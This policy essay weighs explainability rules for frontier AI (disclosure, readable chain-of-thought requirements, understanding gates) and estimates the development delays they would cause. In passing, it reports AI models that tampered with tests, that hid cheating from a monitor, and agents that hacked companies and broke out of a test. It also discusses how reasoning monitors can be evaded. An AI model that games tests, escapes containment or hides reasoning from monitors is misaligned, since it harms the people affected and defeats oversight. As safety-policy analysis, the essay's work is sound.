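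McCluskey's case for the rule as a safety measure depends on which systems would be expensive to explain. Inspectors can vary "height" because people and the AI share the concept. If a system thinks in concepts that humans lack, inspectors have nothing familiar to vary, so explaining the system is much more expensive. McCluskey expects such systems to be hard to align, meaning hard to make pursue the goals that people intend. The rule would therefore be most expensive for the systems that worry him most, which would give companies a reason to build something else.

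But the systems that use the most unfamiliar concepts aren't always the most dangerous. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) notes that AI predicts DNA and protein sequences increasingly well, using patterns that people often struggle to understand. Such a system would be hard to explain but has little scope to deceive anyone. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing, and the OpenAI model that tampered with its programming tests often planned the cheating in readable text. Lawmakers could exempt specialised scientific systems, but the burden of the requirement would still only roughly match the risk. McCluskey himself expects only a modest match.

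He also thought such a law would probably either be so broad that it damaged valuable software or have loopholes that defeated its purpose. He expected companies and regulators to argue endlessly about whether an explanation was good enough, with no guarantee that it was accurate. He considered strong laws politically impossible in 2023 and wanted to design one that could pass after "some unexpected fire alarm". In his view, the rule might come close to banning AI progress, or it might slow risky approaches more than safe ones. He ended the post with only a lukewarm endorsement of the idea.

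The events of 2026 look a lot like that fire alarm. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists attacks by AI agents besides the one on Hugging Face, including OpenAI agents that attacked the software service RubyGems in May and a Gemini model that broke out of a test and hacked several companies. In September Amodei wrote that a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. But so far lawmakers have mostly proposed measures other than explainability requirements. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports, tests before deployment and ways to shut systems down.

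### Disclosure: tell the public how you look inside

In his 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, but thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie. He thought it was too early to require companies to perform such scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should ask them to do. He instead wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which were more careful.

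The state frontier AI laws already require part of this. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Tam reports that Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits in 2028. A company could comply with both states' laws without doing any interpretability research.

Other researchers want developers to disclose measures that are easier to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators. Two cover the quality of a model's written reasoning (how natural and how faithful it is), and two cover how well monitoring works (how much a monitor detects, and how much the reasoning helps it). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed some of this information, but none covered all four indicators.

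Disclosure's main weakness is that it doesn't stop companies from releasing models. OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Reporting requirements also have gaps. CNA notes that a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has been harmed.

Disclosure would delay advanced AI very little, perhaps by the few days a year estimated earlier for compliance in general. It could even lead to widespread use sooner by encouraging better interpretability. Amodei points out that the law sometimes keeps opaque models out of fields such as mortgage lending, where companies must explain their decisions.

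### Readable reasoning: keep the model thinking in words

A second kind of rule would require developers to preserve a chain of thought that people can follow. This is a much weaker requirement than a full explanation of the model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is plausible to monitor a transformer by reading its written reasoning. A transformer processes each word through a fixed series of layers. Information from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only if the model writes a word and then reads it, so long enough reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because the model first learned to write from human writing, but nothing forces it to keep using words with their ordinary meanings.

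Developers could lose this readability without meaning to. They increasingly train models by rewarding correct results, which does not reward clear reasoning. Training a model to keep its reasoning short or inoffensive could also teach it to leave out what matters. The biggest change would be a design, which some researchers call "neuralese", that passes the model's internal state straight back to its first layer without turning it into words. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes this as the most worrying route, because internal states are still very hard to interpret.

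Readable reasoning has unusually broad support. Korbak and colleagues come from several rival companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed their paper. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), developers should, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". The forum is an industry body, and its advice is voluntary.

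*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a coordination problem that could justify going beyond voluntary advice. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but a company that did so alone could lose to a rival with a cheaper, unreadable model. The report calls the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". Its size determines whether a voluntary agreement would be enough or governments would need a law or a treaty. O'Keefe and Winter also argue that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of scrutability.

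Some supporters are wary of a strict rule. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought as it is now could block better safety methods, such as training the reasoning itself to be safer. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a later piece by a co-author of Delaney's report, says the idea seemed less of a clear win than when the team began. It says there is a real risk of such policies backfiring, and calls for technical researchers to find out how much efficiency neuralese would add.

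If neuralese adds only a little capability, an explainability requirement would mostly redirect research towards designs that people can monitor. If it adds a lot, the requirement would also delay development, because developers would need more compute to reach the same capability.

### A gate: no training or release until someone understands the model

The strictest explainability requirement would bar developers from training or releasing a model until they could show that they understood how it works. Amodei makes the best argument for such a rule, although he doesn't propose one. He expects powerful AI to be central to the economy and national security, and calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how it works. The checkpoints that he and OpenAI now support come closest to this rule, but they require evidence of safety, which a developer might be able to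 provide without understanding how the model works inside. MIRI's proposed treaty would have a similar effect on speed, since it would hold AI back for as long as safety research needs.

Critics doubt that advanced AI could ever meet an explainability requirement. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that models will become harder to explain as they grow, perhaps impossibly so. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because people can benefit from a model even when both the model and its explanation are wrong. According to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022), the computer scientist Peter Norvig has argued that people are also bad at explaining their decisions, so it's better to judge an AI system by watching its results over time. That is reasonable advice for a spam filter,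 but much less reassuring for a system whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

The effect also depends on the stage at which the requirement applies. A requirement that applied only at release would not restrict internal use. Requiring explainability before training would delay development, but a company would have to understand a model that doesn't exist yet, presumably by studying smaller versions of it.

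### Turning extra compute into months

A disclosure or readability rule makes AI development more expensive, and the delay from a fixed extra cost is easy to estimate. Suppose that a developer's compute grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a rule raises the compute needed for a given capability by a fraction *r*, the developer has to wait until effective compute has grown by the same proportion:

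delay in years = ln(1 + r) / ln 15

The natural logarithm, ln, appears because the growth is exponential. If the rule doubles the compute needed, *r* is 1 and the delay is 0.69/2.71, or about a quarter of a year. A 25% overhead causes a delay of about a month. The table also gives the delays for the slower tenfold growth implied by the estimates cited earlier.

| Compute needed for the same capability | Delay if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Delay if it grows tenfold a year |
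|---|---|---|
| 25% more | 1 month | 1.2 months |
| Twice as much | 3.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times as much | 10 months | 12 months |
| 100 times as much | 20 months | 24 months |

Like a one-off cut in compute, a fixed overhead causes this delay only once.

This calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that the overhead is the same at every scale, that all the leading developers comply, and that the rule leaves the growth rate unchanged. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If unreadable designs kept improving faster than readable ones, the overhead would rise over time. An overhead that grew by 25% every year would cut annual growth from 15-fold to 12-fold and add about a month to each year of progress. The formula also ignores the effect on AI research labour. If readable models were slower at research too, the delay would be longer than the table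 shows.

A gate differs from an overhead because more compute doesn't necessarily get a model through it. If researchers learn how to pass the gate on date U, and a developer would otherwise have had the model on date T₀, the delay is U − T₀, or zero if U comes first. In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. On that timeline, a gate would delay a model otherwise due in October 2027 by two and a half to seven and a half years. If Anthropic met its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, the delay could be close to zero. If explanation never catches up, which Sarkar thinks is possible, the gate would be a permanent ban.

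The gate would also affect U. Companies that couldn't proceed without better interpretability would move researchers and chips into it, and AI systems could do some of the work. That would shorten the delay by an unknown amount. Full understanding is harder to reach than Amodei's scan, so a gate that required full understanding could stay closed much longer than his dates imply.

### What explanation costs

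Some kinds of AI can be made understandable with almost no loss of accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a neural network from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where most survived. Doctors who followed it would have sent vulnerable people home. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that a model could predict pneumonia deaths about as accurately as opaque ones while letting doctors read and correct it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that understandable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, as in medicine or credit.

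Language models don't work from a table like that, and making their internal workings readable takes far more resources. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights (the numbers that connect their parts) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each part of a model could then influence only a few others, which made it harder for the model to spread one idea across many parts.

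The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The researchers understood one circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, well enough to predict a failure. The model tracked depth by averaging over the whole text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and confuse it. Long lists did confuse the model, and they also confused ordinary models of similar ability. An explainability gate would need predictions of this kind for a whole frontier model.

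That is a long way off. Each circuit took roughly a day of a researcher's time. Removing more weights from a model of a fixed size made it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters, thousands of times as many. Gao and colleagues call the sparse models "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from a year later, reports that the method still needs substantially more compute than ordinary training and still runs into difficulty at the same size.

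If the penalty were a hundredfold, the formula would give a delay of about 20 months. That estimate is unreliable because the formula assumes that a developer can get a readable frontier model by spending more, and nobody yet knows how to build one on any budget. Gao and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and translating between them. Companies could then study the sparse model and sell the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues' results for this approach are preliminary.

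Keeping reasoning readable seems to require a much smaller sacrifice. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which makes the model cheaper to run. Another AI model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how understandable and complete it was. On a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

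They then retrained the model, rewarding reasoning that made its answer easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings in length. The method did less well on other tests. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

Suppose the first round of training had halved the length of the reasoning. Keeping 80% of the savings would leave the reasoning at 60% of its original length instead of 50%, so the model would write 20% more than a rival with unreadable reasoning. If a company spent all its compute on generating reasoning, this would delay it by about 25 days, and returning to the original length would delay it by about three months. These are probably overestimates of the delay from longer reasoning, because companies also use compute for other things.

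The experiment covers only shorter reasoning, though. It didn't measure what companies would give up by avoiding neuralese, which could be the larger loss. GPT-OSS-120B is also well behind the frontier. Evidence from stronger models is limited, but *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that several frontier models of the time scored highly for monitorability on difficult tests. A rule based on such scores would have been almost no burden on those models' developers in 2025. It might be a greater burden now, given the decline that OpenAI reported in Astra.

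Economists have also studied mandatory explanations, but for a different purpose. Mohammadi and colleagues model two companies that sell an AI-based product, such as loans. Each company chooses how much to explain its decisions, then sets the product's quality, and then its price. A government that wants to maximise total welfare can require a level of explanation, make it optional or leave the market alone.

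In the model, requiring some explanation often makes society better off, but requiring full explanation can leave both companies and customers worse off. Customers differ in how much they value explanations, so companies that can offer different amounts can serve different customers and avoid a ruinous price war. A strict requirement prevents this.

This result doesn't measure how much explanations would slow AI. Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of adopting explanation methods at zero, because free software exists for uses such as credit-scoring models. That assumption would be badly wrong for a frontier language model. Lower profits could slow AI indirectly by leaving less money for chips, but the companies in Mohammadi and colleagues' model don't train anything new.

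### Would companies learn to fake it?

A company that must explain its models has a reason to give inspectors explanations they will like, whether or not they are true. The pressure could also make models worse. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend that companies show chains of thought to users, because embarrassing reasoning would tempt companies to train it to look safe. A law that penalized companies when their models' reasoning looked alarming would create the same temptation.

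Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing unreadable reasoning rather than bad reasoning. A model that wrote down a plan to cheat would then comply with the readability rule, and the company would have to deal with the cheating separately. Inspectors could also alter the written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning may not have produced it. McCluskey's inspectors would rely entirely on experiments like this.

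Another experiment by Anwar and colleagues suggests that developers can partly undo deception. They took a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding it from a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the cheating. The training for predictable answers reduced the cheating from 86% of tasks to 27%, and the monitor then caught 37% of what remained, with false alarms on 4% of honest solutions. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

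### Are the methods ready for a law?

Amodei's point that lawmakers wouldn't know what to require still holds for interpretability scans. It is a weaker objection to disclosure, which lets companies choose their methods, and to a readability rule, which can use scores like those of Emmons and colleagues. Any capable language model can calculate these scores, but Emmons and colleagues say they don't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor. Korbak and colleagues add that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given use.

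A legislature could respond by writing the duty into law and letting an agency set the score later, once researchers know more. That makes the delay harder to predict. It also gives companies time to adopt neuralese before the rule takes effect, and a rule that came after they had all switched would set them back far more than one that prevented the switch.

The objection is decisive, at least for now, against a law that makes full understanding a condition of approval. No inspector could say what evidence would meet that condition, so the law would work as a ban even if it wasn't written as one.

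### What if rivals don't follow?

Amodei argued in 2025 that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, competition would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He hoped export controls would give the United States a lead of one or two years, part of which could be used for interpretability. Epoch AI, however, puts the average gap at seven months. A 25% overhead would use up about one of those months, and a doubling would use up three. A gate that stayed closed for two and a half years would last several times longer than the lead.

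If only one company accepted a three-month handicap, it could lose its place to an American rival. Delaney and colleagues therefore sketch ways to verify that everyone complies, and want governments to start building the infrastructure for this now.

McCluskey thought China would be right to assume that the United States wouldn't enforce an explainability law under the politics of 2023. But if something alarmed Americans enough to make them enforce it, he expected the same arguments to persuade China. That may be optimistic, but a readability rule would be easier to verify than limits on research. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can check whether they reason in words. Outsiders can't inspect unreleased models, though, so a Chinese company could switch to neuralese for its internal research and hide the change until it released something.
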